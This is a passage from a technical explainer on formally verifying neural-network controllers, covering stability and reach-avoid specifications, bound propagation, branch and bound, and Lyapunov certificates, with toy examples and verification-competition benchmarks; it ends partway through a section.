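# Stability and reach-avoid specifications for learned controllers, and the verification tools each needs

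## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the measured state of a machine or process and returns a command for it. An adaptive cruise controller, for example, takes the car's speed and the gap to the car in front, and returns an acceleration. The controller is "learned" because a training procedure sets the constants in the function, instead of a person deriving them from the physics by hand. The procedure adjusts them by trial and error in simulation, or by imitating a slower controller, until the behaviour looks good. After training, the controller is an ordinary mathematical function with many fixed constants.

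Verifying a learned controller means proving that every run of the machine it controls, from every allowed starting state, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what those runs must do. Most controller specifications belong to one of two families, defined loosely here. A stability specification requires the machine to settle at one fixed resting state, as a drone does when it hovers. A reach-avoid specification requires it to stay out of unsafe states and usually to reach some target set, and different runs may end in different places. Both families concern the same mathematical object, and most current tools use the same basic methods for both.

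### The closed loop

Control engineers call the machine the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) that, together with the commands to come, fixes its future. The command is the control input u, and the controller is a function π with u = π(x). In discrete time the plant moves in steps, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), and putting the controller into the plant's equation gives

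x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k)).

This combined system is the closed loop. It has no free input, so the starting state determines the whole run unless the model includes random or unknown disturbances. Verifying the network alone, called open-loop verification, proves much less than verifying the closed loop. A network can output moderate commands at every state and still steer the plant into a wall, because errors build up over many steps.

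The continuous-time version replaces steps with rates of change, ẋ(t) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). In most machines, though, a computer measures the state at intervals and keeps sending the last command until the next measurement, while the plant continues to move smoothly. Goubault and Putot define such a loop in *Reachability and stability analysis of controlled and hybrid systems* by holding u(t) constant from each sampling time τ_k up to the next, with the sampling times one control period apart.

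The control period can determine whether the loop works. For example, the same controller u = −0.5x behaves differently on the plant ẋ = u at three different periods. With a period of 1, the state halves between samples. With a period of 4, the state changes sign at every sample and never shrinks. With a period of 5, its distance from zero grows by half at every sample.

A proof therefore has to be about the loop as built, including the hold between control updates, which not every tool can model. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition for closed-loop verification. The control period varies between benchmarks; for example, it is 0.1 seconds for a cruise controller and 1 second for one controller of a cart with a rotating weight. One of the four entrants, immrax, supports only continuous feedback and analyses each benchmark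 without the hold, so its results apply to a slightly different system. Discretisation raises a similar issue. The competition's discrete-time benchmarks come from forward Euler integration, x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k)Δt, which treats the rate of change as constant over each step. Extending a proof about the discretised loop to the original plant requires a further argument about the error.

### Two small systems

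Two toy closed loops are small enough to check by hand. Both use the most common building block of neural networks, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

**System A** has a single number as its state. The plant is x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, and the controller is a network with two neurons, u = −ReLU(0.5x) + ReLU(−0.5x). For positive x only the first neuron is active and for negative x only the second, and in both cases u = −0.5x. Hence x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k. A run from 1 goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards 0, and a run that starts at 0 stays there. That makes 0 an equilibrium, a state the loop never leaves once it is there. (This is also the loop ẋ = u from above, sampled once per unit of time.)

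**System B** is a vehicle that passes an obstacle. Its state is a forward position x and a lateral position y:

x_{k+1} = x_k + 1,

y_{k+1} = y_k + 0.3[ReLU(4 − x_k) − ReLU(3 − x_k)].

Runs start at x = 0 with y anywhere in [0.2, 0.6]. The unsafe states are those with x in [4, 6] and |y| below 1. While x is at most 3 the bracket equals 1 and the vehicle moves sideways by 0.3 per step. From x = 4 onwards both neurons output zero and it drives straight on. The two extreme starts give these runs:

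| Step k | x | y from 0.2 | y from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 and later | 5, 6, 7, … | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Every run therefore makes four sideways moves and ends at lateral position y_0 + 1.2. The smallest final value is 1.4, which clears the obstacle by 0.4. System B does what its designer wants, even though it has no equilibrium because x grows by 1 at every step. Two runs that start 0.4 apart also stay 0.4 apart.

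### Why test runs prove nothing about the rest

The argument for System B worked because its two neurons allow a formula for all runs at once. A trained network with thousands of neurons does not, and the obvious substitute is to simulate many runs and look. Suppose training had left System B's controller with three more neurons, which add

−1000 ReLU(y − 0.301) + 2000 ReLU(y − 0.302) − 1000 ReLU(y − 0.303)

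to the sideways move. This sum is zero everywhere except for y between 0.301 and 0.303, where it dips to −1. Someone who tests the starts 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and so on up to 0.60 will see 41 safe runs. The run from 0.302 jumps to −0.398 at the first step, arrives at x = 4 with y = 0.502, and hits the obstacle. Random testing does not do much better: a hundred random starts would miss the bad band more than three times in four.

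Finer testing can still miss such a band, because a neural network imposes no useful limit on how narrow the band may be. The number of points in a test grid also grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. With 100 values per coordinate, a six-dimensional state requires 10^12 points. Smarter search helps but can still miss violations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose designers planted violations that standard gradient-based search has trouble finding.

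In continuous time, even the tested runs are not quite certain, because a simulator only approximates the solution of the differential equation. Goubault and Putot call this unsound unless one also computes the approximation error, since the simulated run can miss an unsafe state that the true one enters. The error can also make a safe run look unsafe. Sasaki and colleagues report that when a random simulation appears to break the specification, CORA, one of the tools in the closed-loop competition, recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before counting it as a violation.

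### Verified, falsified, unknown

A single bad run in testing is enough to refute the claim. Searching for such a run is called falsification. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts from a large batch of guesses, moves each one in the direction that most reduces the safety margin, and projects it back into the allowed set whenever it leaves.

A verification tool has three possible outputs. "Verified" means a proof covers every allowed starting state. "Falsified" means the tool has found a concrete counterexample, which anyone can check by running it. "Unknown" means the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample within its time limit. A tool is sound if it never outputs "verified" for a false claim. Soundness alone doesn't make a tool useful, because a tool that always outputs "unknown" is also sound.

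An "unknown" result is not evidence of danger. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a simple controller to get a wheeled vehicle past two obstacles. All of its sampled runs missed the obstacles, but the computed bounds on the vehicle's position were loose enough to touch one, so they could not prove that the vehicle would always avoid a collision.

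The field treats a wrong answer as much worse than no answer, and the scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues set out reflect this. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than fifteen times in sixteen. One entrant, SobolBox, comes close to guessing. It samples the network, looks for the extremes of its output, and reports that the property holds if the extremes it finds don't violate the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main track, and the organisers marked only two of its answers there as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. This is only weak evidence that the other answers were right, because the organisers generally do not know the true answers and can detect a wrong "verified" only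 if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

A verifier that is sound on paper can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. NeuralSAT, a full-scale verifier that finished fourth, had 94 answers in the same column, and an early prototype called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Rounding can also cause errors. Many proofs assume exact real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the two can disagree about a state right at the edge of the specification. To account for this, the 2026 rules give full points to a counterexample that breaks the property only when a tolerance of 10^−4 is allowed in the network's output, but they don't let it overturn another tool's proof.

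### Bound propagation

The standard way to prove a specification over infinitely many states is to turn it into inequalities of the form F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may contain the plant, the controller and other functions. A computer then calculates a guaranteed lower bound on F over that box. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds everywhere in the box. Bound propagation finds such a bound by passing guaranteed bounds through the calculation of F, one operation at a time.

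The crudest version uses intervals. If x in System A can be anywhere in [−1, 1], each neuron receives a value in [−0.5, 0.5] and outputs a value in [0, 0.5]. The command u is the second output minus the first, so it lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the next state x + u lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This bound is correct but nearly useless, since the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 to occur together, although u is always −0.5 when x = 1. It ignores every dependence between quantities, and the resulting overestimate compounds over many steps.

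Linear bounds keep much of that dependence. Instead of a range, each neuron gets two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU whose input z lies in a known interval [a, b]:

- If b ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If a ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If a < 0 < b, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α between 0 and 1.

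The upper line in the last case is the chord across the kink. The lower line may have any slope α in the permitted range, and that freedom turns out to matter. For System A, write p = ReLU(0.5x) and q = ReLU(−0.5x), so that the next state is x − p + q. An upper bound on it needs a lower line for p, because p enters with a minus sign, and an upper line for q. The rule gives p ≥ 0.5αx and q ≤ −0.25x + 0.25. Substituting both,

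x − p + q ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

We first use the range of x here. With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 1 on [−1, 1], which is tighter than the interval bound. With α = 1, it is at most 0.5, which is the true maximum. The lower bound works the same way. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, tunes the slope for each neuron by gradient ascent.

In a deep network, the calculation runs backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's neurons with their lines, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and continues until only x remains. The tightest simple way to get each neuron's input interval is to run the same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to it. According to Li and colleagues, a single pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. They also give lines for sines, products and many other operations, which makes the method useful for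 control because the plant's equations can go through the same computation as the network.

### Branch and bound

Often the bound comes out just too loose. Branch and bound deals with this by cutting the box into pieces and bounding each piece separately:

1. Compute the bound on the whole box. If it proves the inequality, stop.
2. Otherwise search the box for a counterexample. If one turns up, the claim is false.
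3. Otherwise cut the box in two and treat each half in the same way.
4. Output "verified" once no unproven piece remains, or "unknown" when time runs out.

Suppose we want to prove that System A, started in [−1, 1], lies in [−0.6, 0.6] after one step. Linear bounds with α fixed at 0 give [−1, 1], which is too loose. If we split the starting interval at zero, both neurons have inputs of known sign on each half, so the linear bounds become exact. They give [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0], which proves the claim with two pieces. Interval bounds can also prove it, but they need more pieces. On [0, 1] they still allow a next state of 1, and repeated halving needs eight pieces in all, with the smallest at the ends of the starting interval.

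The procedure stays sound because the pieces together cover the box. The soundness proof in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) relies on the fact that every run in a piece is also in at least one of the parts it is cut into. A tool can also split on things other than the starting states. It can split on whether a particular neuron is active, which removes that neuron's kink from the problem, or, in a closed loop over many steps, on the state at an intermediate step. *Closing the Loop* reports that on two benchmarks, with the same number of pieces, allowing intermediate cuts gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting the starting box alone, but took somewhat longer to compute.

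Where the box is cut matters, and a common rule is to multiply its width in each coordinate by the steepness of the linear bound in that coordinate, then cut along the coordinate with the largest product. The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. Even so, the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice the work grows exponentially in the worst case. Halving every side of a twelve-dimensional box just once yields 4,096 pieces. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers that left 2,994 unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

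### Other ways to get a proof

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as Z3 and dReal, take the negation of the specification as a logical formula and either find values that satisfy it, which form a counterexample, or show that none exist. Mixed-integer programming encodes the network exactly, with a binary variable for whether each ReLU is active, and runs an optimisation solver on the result. Semidefinite programming replaces the network with convex constraints on a matrix. An optimiser can handle these constraints reliably, but they also allow behaviours that the network cannot produce.

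Li and colleagues argue that these methods scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. They belong to the group that develops α,β-CROWN, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the 2026 competition supports their argument, since its best performers combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The approaches can also be used together. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN narrows the range of every neuron with bound propagation, then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

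## What exactly does each kind of specification require?

Bound propagation and branch and bound prove formulas, so someone must first write the engineer's requirement as a formula. "Hover at one metre" can become a claim about a single point over unlimited time or about a band of altitudes over the next five seconds. A closed-loop system can satisfy either claim and violate the other.

### Stability and attractivity

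Suppose a closed loop has an equilibrium. Choose coordinates that put it at x = 0, and write ‖x‖ for the distance of a state x from it. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use the standard pair of conditions:

- Stability, in the sense of Lyapunov: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every run with ‖x_0‖ < δ has ‖x_k‖ < ε at all steps k.
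- Attractivity: there is an η > 0 such that every run with ‖x_0‖ < η converges to 0. If runs converge from every starting state, the equilibrium is globally attractive.

An equilibrium with both properties is asymptotically stable. The ε-δ condition requires that for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every run starting within δ of the equilibrium stays less than ε away from it. In System A, where the state halves at every step, δ = ε always works because the distance never grows.

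A hanging pendulum without friction is stable but not attractive. A light push causes a small swing that never dies out. In *Asymptotic Behavior*, Boisgérault proves this using the pendulum's energy, which stays constant along each run and is lowest when the pendulum hangs at rest. A run that starts with more than this minimum energy never loses the excess, so it cannot converge to rest. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) gives a simpler example, a system in the plane whose runs circle the origin forever at a constant distance.

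Asymptotic stability puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Exponential stability does, because it requires constants C ≥ 1 and λ between 0 and 1 such that, for all starts near enough to the equilibrium,

‖x_k‖ ≤ C λ^k ‖x_0‖ at every step k.

System A satisfies this with C = 1 and λ = 0.5. The loop x_{k+1} = x_k − x_k³ is asymptotically stable at 0, but no λ below 1 works because its state shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(2k). System A takes four steps to get from 0.1 to below 0.01, while the cubic loop takes about 5,000.

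The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which runs converge to the equilibrium. For System A it is the whole line. For the cubic loop it is the open interval from −√2 to √2, and a run that starts exactly at √2 jumps between √2 and −√2 forever. A proof of local asymptotic stability does not establish how large this region is. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, therefore distinguish between convergence from some set around the equilibrium and convergence from a set the engineer has fixed in advance. Someone who knows the range of states a machine will start in needs the second property.

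### Vinograd's example

It is tempting to think that if every run converges to a point, that point must be stable. This is false, and a system from Boisgérault's slides is simple enough to show why. In polar coordinates it is

ṙ = r(1 − r), θ̇ = r(1 − cos θ).

The point with r = 1 and θ = 0 is an equilibrium. Every run that starts away from the origin converges to it, because r tends to 1 and θ increases towards the next multiple of 2π. But a run that starts on the circle r = 1 at θ = 0.01, just past the equilibrium, has to go all the way round and approach it from the other side, because the angle can't decrease. On the way it passes the opposite point of the circle, at distance 2 from the equilibrium. Starting closer only delays this, so no δ works for ε = 1. A run that starts at angle θ_0 reaches the opposite point after a time cot(θ_0/2), which is about 200 for θ_0 = 0.01 and 2,000 for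 θ_0 = 0.001.

One could object that this system has a second equilibrium, at the origin, so one run does not converge. Vinograd's example removes that exception. In the form Boisgérault gives, it is

ẋ = [x²(y − x) + y⁵] / q,

ẏ = y²(y − 2x) / q,

with q = x² + y²(1 + (x² + y²)²), and with both rates equal to zero at the origin. The denominator q is positive everywhere else, so it affects how fast the state moves along a path but not the path itself. The origin is the only equilibrium: ẏ = 0 requires y = 0 or y = 2x, and in both cases ẋ = 0 then forces x = 0.

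A run that starts on the x-axis goes straight to the origin, because there ẏ = 0 and ẋ = −x. A run that starts slightly above the origin, at (0, ε), first climbs away from it. While y is small, ẏ is close to y, so the height grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. The y⁵ term gradually pushes the run to the right. Once the run crosses the line y = 2x, its height begins to fall, and it curves back down to the origin. Boisgérault simulates the start (0, 10^−10) and finds that the run gets more than a distance of 1 from the origin before it returns. At the growth rate above, the height takes roughly 23 units of time to grow from 10^−10 to 1.

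Boisgérault infers from a plot that all runs converge and does not prove it, but the example is well known, and *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) also lists it as an attractor that is not stable. A drone with these dynamics would recover from every gust, but even an arbitrarily light gust in the wrong direction would first push it far off course.

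Such systems lack a common deadline. Each run eventually gets close to the equilibrium and stays close, but the time this takes has no upper limit as the starting point moves towards the equilibrium. A common deadline implies stability, as Boisgérault proves. The proof considers a ball around the equilibrium and assumes that all runs starting in it are back inside it from time τ onwards. Over the finite time before τ, a small enough change in the starting point changes the run only slightly, so runs from a sufficiently small inner ball stay in the larger ball until τ. By assumption, they are also in it from τ onwards. Boisgérault therefore defines asymptotic stability directly as convergence with a common deadline.

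Edwards and colleagues want to state all their specifications in terms of sets, so they define stability to mean that every run from some set of starting states reaches the equilibrium, possibly only in the limit of infinite time, and stays there. This definition has no ε-δ condition, and Vinograd's system satisfies its literal wording. The omission doesn't weaken their proofs, because they use Lyapunov functions, which also guarantee the missing condition.

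### Stability of a set

Both conditions extend from a point to a closed set A if we replace ‖x‖ with the distance from x to the nearest point of A. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines set stability this way, with a common deadline for convergence. It also requires the conditions to hold under every disturbance within a given bound.

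In the polar system above, the equilibrium on the circle is not stable, but the circle as a whole is asymptotically stable because |r − 1| shrinks along every run that starts near it. Enlarging a set can also destroy its stability. The system ẋ = x − x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The set {−1, 1} is stable and attracts every run except the one that stays at 0. The set {−1, 0, 1} attracts every run, but it is not stable because a run that starts at 0.001 approaches 1 and, on the way, passes x = 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the nearest point of the set. *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026) uses the same two sets to make this point.

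A stability specification can refer to a set instead of a single point, in which case different runs may end in different places. Stability is still distinctive in that it concerns every neighbourhood of the set, however small, and unlimited time.

### Avoid, reach, reach-avoid, reach-avoid-stay

For the other family, the engineer supplies an initial set X_0, an unsafe set X_U, a target set X_G and a time limit T, which may be infinite. The specifications are:

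- Avoid: every run from X_0 stays outside X_U at all times up to T.
- Reach: every run from X_0 is in X_G at some time τ ≤ T.
- Reach-avoid: every run from X_0 is in X_G at some time τ ≤ T, and stays outside X_U until then.
- Reach-avoid-stay: every run from X_0 is in X_G at all times from some τ ≤ T onwards, and never enters X_U.

The sets can involve any part of the state. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a state is unsafe if the gap to the car in front is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, so the same gap can be safe at one speed and unsafe at another.

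Specifications also differ in when the system must reach its target. A robot navigation benchmark in the same competition requires the robot to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at exactly six seconds. A benchmark that models a car as a unicycle requires the car to enter its target at any time within ten seconds. If there is no fixed time limit, the order of the quantifiers matters. Meng and colleagues require one arrival time that works for all runs from X_0, while Edwards and colleagues allow each run its own.

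A reach-avoid specification constrains a run only until it reaches the target. In System B, the vehicle that passes an obstacle, let the target be x = 7 with y between 1.4 and 1.8. All runs reach the target at step 7, so the specification holds, and then they continue past it. If the unsafe set includes a wall at x = 20, every run hits the wall, but the specification still holds. Edwards and colleagues warn of this possibility.

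There are two ways to specify that a run must eventually stay in a final set. In the first, the engineer gives only the final set, and runs may enter and leave it several times before they stay. In the second, the engineer also gives a smaller goal set inside the final set, and a run must remain in the final set once it has reached the goal.

Authors sometimes use the term "reach-avoid" for avoidance alone, with no target. This is defensible when there is a time limit, because one can add a clock to the state and define the target as "the clock shows T". Avoiding X_U up to time T is then a reach-avoid specification. (In System B, x is already such a clock, because it counts the steps.) Without a time limit, this construction doesn't work, and a proof of avoidance doesn't establish whether the system ever reaches a target.

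When random noise acts on the plant, a requirement on every run is often impossible to meet, so the specification includes a probability threshold ρ. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, require that for every starting state x_0 in X_0,

P(there is a step τ with x_τ in X_G and x_t outside X_U for all t < τ) ≥ ρ.

In one example, a robot in a warehouse with slippery floors has to get from the centre of one room to the centre of the next. The initial and target sets are squares with sides of 0.2, one unit apart, the walls are the unsafe set, and the probability threshold ρ is 0.88. The threshold applies to each starting state separately, so a high probability of success from one part of the initial square cannot make up for a low probability from another.

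### What can a finite run refute?

Computer scientists have long divided specifications for programs into safety and liveness properties. A safety property rules out some bad event, and any run that violates it does so within a finite time, after which no continuation can satisfy it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines a liveness property as one for which every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it, so observing a run for a finite time can never show that it violates the property.

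An avoid specification is a safety property because a run that enters the unsafe set has permanently violated it. "Reach the target eventually" is a liveness property. Reach-avoid without a time limit is usually called "until", and the slides *Defining Liveness* describe it as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is that no unsafe state occurs before the target, and the liveness property is that the target eventually occurs.

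A time limit makes reach-avoid a safety property, so one finite run can refute it. The newsletter Computer Things notes that all requirements to do something within a finite time are safety properties. If the deadline T passes before the run reaches the target, no continuation can correct the failure. Reach-avoid-stay with a fixed deadline is also a safety property, even though the run must stay in the target forever, because any moment outside the target after the deadline is a violation. Without a fixed deadline, leaving the target at step 1,000 is not a violation, because the run may still return for good at step 1,001.

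This classification is based only on the run, not on the closed-loop equations. With those equations, one can sometimes refute a liveness claim too. For example, if the equations show that a run has come to rest at an equilibrium outside the target, the run will never reach the target.

Asymptotic stability doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Attractivity is a liveness property, because a run that is still far from the equilibrium after a million steps may yet converge. For one fixed pair of ε and δ, the ε-δ condition is an ordinary avoid specification, where the initial set is the ball of radius δ and the unsafe set is everything at distance ε or more. *How Deduction Systems Can Help You To Verify Stability Properties* (2024), which splits its proof of asymptotic stability into attractivity and the ε-δ condition, accordingly gives "safety" as another name for the latter. But the full condition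 requires a suitable δ for every ε, and no single run that starts away from the equilibrium can refute that, because δ might be smaller than the run's starting distance. Refuting stability requires an ε for which every δ fails, such as ε = 1 in Vinograd's example, and showing this takes an argument about infinitely many runs.

Tripakis also states a theorem of Alpern and Schneider that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The theorem covers only properties that each individual run has or lacks. The ε-δ condition relates all the runs near the equilibrium to each other, so the theorem doesn't contradict any of the above.

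Asymptotic stability requires both stability and convergence, and stability makes convergence easier to prove. Convergence means that, for every tolerance ε, the run eventually gets within ε of the equilibrium and stays there. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) proves that if the equilibrium is stable, it is enough to show that the run eventually gets within every tolerance. For each ε, stability provides a δ such that a run that gets within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε from then on.

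Exponential stability with stated constants requires that ‖x_k‖ ≤ C λ^k ‖x_0‖ at every step k, from every state x_0 in a given set, for specific values of C and λ. It is a safety property, because a run that exceeds the bound at any step refutes it. For example, System A does not satisfy the bound with C = 1 and λ = 0.4, because starting from x_0 = 1 gives |x_1| = 0.5, which is greater than 0.4. If the given set surrounds the equilibrium, the bound also implies both stability and convergence. Ordinary asymptotic stability doesn't specify C and λ, so no finite run can refute it.

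A single failed run also cannot refute a specification that has a probability threshold. With ρ = 0.88, up to 12 per cent of runs may fail, so one collision is consistent with the claim. Twenty-five collisions in a hundred independent runs from the same start would be strong evidence against it, but not proof.

### The two families compared

| | Asymptotic stability of a point | Reach-avoid with a time limit |
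|---|---|---|
| Reference object | One equilibrium and all its neighbourhoods | Initial, unsafe and target sets |
| Horizon | Unlimited | Up to T |
| What may differ between runs | The path and the speed of convergence, but not the limit | The path, the arrival time and the end point |
| What refutes the claim | A proof that runs arbitrarily near the equilibrium fail to converge, or an ε that no δ answers | One run that enters the unsafe set too early or misses the target until T |
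| What is left unsaid | Whether runs pass through unsafe states, how long they take, how large the region of attraction is | What happens after arrival or after T, and what runs from other starts do |

Aircraft collision avoidance belongs in the right-hand column. Sasaki and colleagues describe the VerticalCAS benchmark, in which a set of neural networks advises a pilot once per second, for example "do not descend". Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's, which is descending towards it at 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second. Even at the slowest of those rates, the vertical separation would be less than 100 feet after two seconds. The specification requires the vertical separation to exceed 100 feet after each of steps 1 to 10, whichever permitted acceleration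 the pilot chooses.

One encounter may end with the aircraft 110 feet apart and another with them 600 feet apart, and both are acceptable. The separation doesn't need to converge to a particular value, and an equilibrium would make no sense because the aircraft keep flying. The countdown to the moment when the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated starts at 25 seconds, so the ten steps end 15 seconds before that moment. A proof of this specification therefore would not show that the aircraft pass each other safely.

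The competition's single-pendulum benchmark requires much less than balancing the pendulum upright. The upright position with zero speed is an equilibrium if the controller applies no torque there, and the natural requirement for balancing is asymptotic stability, meaning that small pushes cause small wobbles that die out. In the benchmark, the pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle only has to lie between 0 and 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. A pendulum that leans at 50 degrees for that half-second satisfies the specification, and so does one that is about to swing through the upright position and fall over on the other side.

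### When "stabilise" means reach and stay

Informal descriptions of a specification can be misleading. Lutz and colleagues write that reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states "can be naturally formulated as Lyapunov stability", by which they mean that a function similar to a Lyapunov function can prove the reach-avoid property. Their formal definition contains no equilibrium, ε or δ, and it does not require the system to stay in the target. Meng and colleagues distinguish the two properties, citing Vinograd's example to show that reaching a set does not imply that the set is stable.

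In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, the goal, as Sasaki and colleagues describe it, is to "stabilize" the altitude, one of the twelve state variables, to the region [0.94, 1.06] and keep it there, within a time horizon of 5 seconds. (Their sentence has "attitude", but the variable is the altitude.) The altitude starts between −0.4 and 0.4, so it has to climb into the region, and the wording does not specify when it must arrive. This is a bounded-time reach-and-stay specification on the altitude alone, so the quadrotor may drift sideways at any speed.

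Neither this specification nor asymptotic stability implies the other. A quadrotor whose altitude keeps oscillating between 0.95 and 1.05 satisfies the benchmark but never converges. One that settles at an altitude of 1 but takes six seconds to enter the region is asymptotically stable, yet fails the benchmark.

Another benchmark, TORA, has a cart on a spring and a rotating weight. Sasaki and colleagues say the goal is to "stabilize the cart at x = 0". Two of its three controllers must bring the cart into a target with position between −0.1 and 0.2 and velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. A cart at rest at x = 0 is outside that target, because the specification requires the cart to be moving when it gets there.

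The cart-pole benchmark comes closest to the ordinary meaning of stability. The controller has to balance a pole on a cart in the middle of a rail, and should "stabilize" it after a settling time of 8 seconds. The formula requires the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity all to stay within ±0.001 from 8 to 10 seconds. It doesn't bound the cart's velocity directly, but the position bound keeps the cart from travelling far in that time.

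Unlike asymptotic stability, the benchmark's specification covers only one tolerance, ε = 0.001, on three of the four coordinates, for one set of starts and for two seconds. It doesn't establish whether the pole would stay within 0.0001 or what happens at eleven seconds. It also doesn't require an equilibrium. If the trained network applies a slight push when the pole is exactly upright and at rest in the middle, that state is not an equilibrium, so it cannot be asymptotically stable. The specification can still hold, as long as the resulting jitter stays inside the box.

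## How is convergence to an equilibrium proved for a neural controller?

Asymptotic stability concerns behavior over unlimited time, so simulation can't prove it, however long the runs. The standard method, which goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov in the 1890s, uses a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, like stored energy that drains away. Checking V doesn't require simulation, because the decrease condition only compares each state with the next one.

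### Lyapunov's theorem

Write the closed loop as x_{k+1} = g(x_k), where g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and place the equilibrium at 0. Let S be a forward invariant set that contains 0, meaning that no run leaves S once inside. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues states the discrete-time theorem with three conditions on V:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other x in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every x in S, for some constant κ > 0.

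Then every run that starts in S converges to 0.

Convergence follows easily if V is continuous and S lies in a closed, bounded set D on which V is positive away from 0. A run from x_0 in S stays in S, so the third condition applies at every step. Hence V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)^k V(x_0), which tends to zero. For any tolerance ε > 0, V has a smallest value m > 0 on the part of D at distance ε or more from 0. Once V(x_k) < m, the state is within ε of 0, and it stays there because V never rises, so the run converges to 0. If S contains a ball around 0, stability also follows. By continuity, that ball contains a smaller one of radius δ around 0 on which V(x) < m, so a run that starts within δ of 0 stays within ε of it.

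Without the assumption that D is bounded, the three conditions do not guarantee convergence. Take the loop x_{k+1} = 2x_k on the set S that consists of 0 and every x ≥ 10. The function V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴) satisfies all three conditions, and away from 0 it falls to about a quarter of its value at each step. Yet every run that starts away from 0 goes to infinity. V can decrease along these runs because it is small far from the equilibrium as well as near it. Restricting the analysis to a box removes the problem because a box is bounded.

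For System A, where the state halves at every step, V(x) = x² works with κ = 0.75. The same V fails for the cubic loop x_{k+1} = x_k − x_k³ because V(g(x))/V(x) equals (1 − x²)², which approaches 1 near the equilibrium, so no κ works. But V(x) = exp(−1/x²), with V(0) = 0, falls by a factor of at least e² ≈ 7.4 at every step from any nonzero state between −1 and 1. So the failure of one V doesn't show that a loop is unstable. Many papers only require V(g(x)) < V(x) away from 0. This weaker condition is enough to prove convergence on a closed, bounded invariant set if g and V are continuous, and x² satisfies it for the cubic loop.

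### Why the region must trap its runs

A one-step inequality settles unlimited time because it holds at every state of S and the run is always at some state of S. If the run leaves S, the argument stops. Consider this loop with two state variables:

x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + y_k,

y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k.

Let V(x, y) = x² + 9y², which at least halves at every step. Suppose an engineer has checked this only on the box B where x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. The run from (1, 1) goes to (1.5, 0.5), so V falls from 10 to 4.5, but the state is now outside B, where the engineer has not checked that V decreases. If the real machine behaves differently there, for example because x doubles at every step once it exceeds 1, the run never returns to B.

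The usual remedy is to certify a sublevel set of V. V cannot rise where the inequality holds, so a run that starts with V < ρ keeps V < ρ as long as it stays in that region. In the example, the ellipse x² + 9y² < 1 fits inside B, so it is forward invariant and all runs that start in it converge. This choice is safe but conservative, because the ellipse has an area of about 1.05 and the box has an area of 4. It also requires V to decrease over the whole box, including corners from which runs may escape. According to the α,β-CROWN tutorial, this approach is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

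### The query over a box

A better condition makes the sublevel set part of the formula. At every x in B, require that

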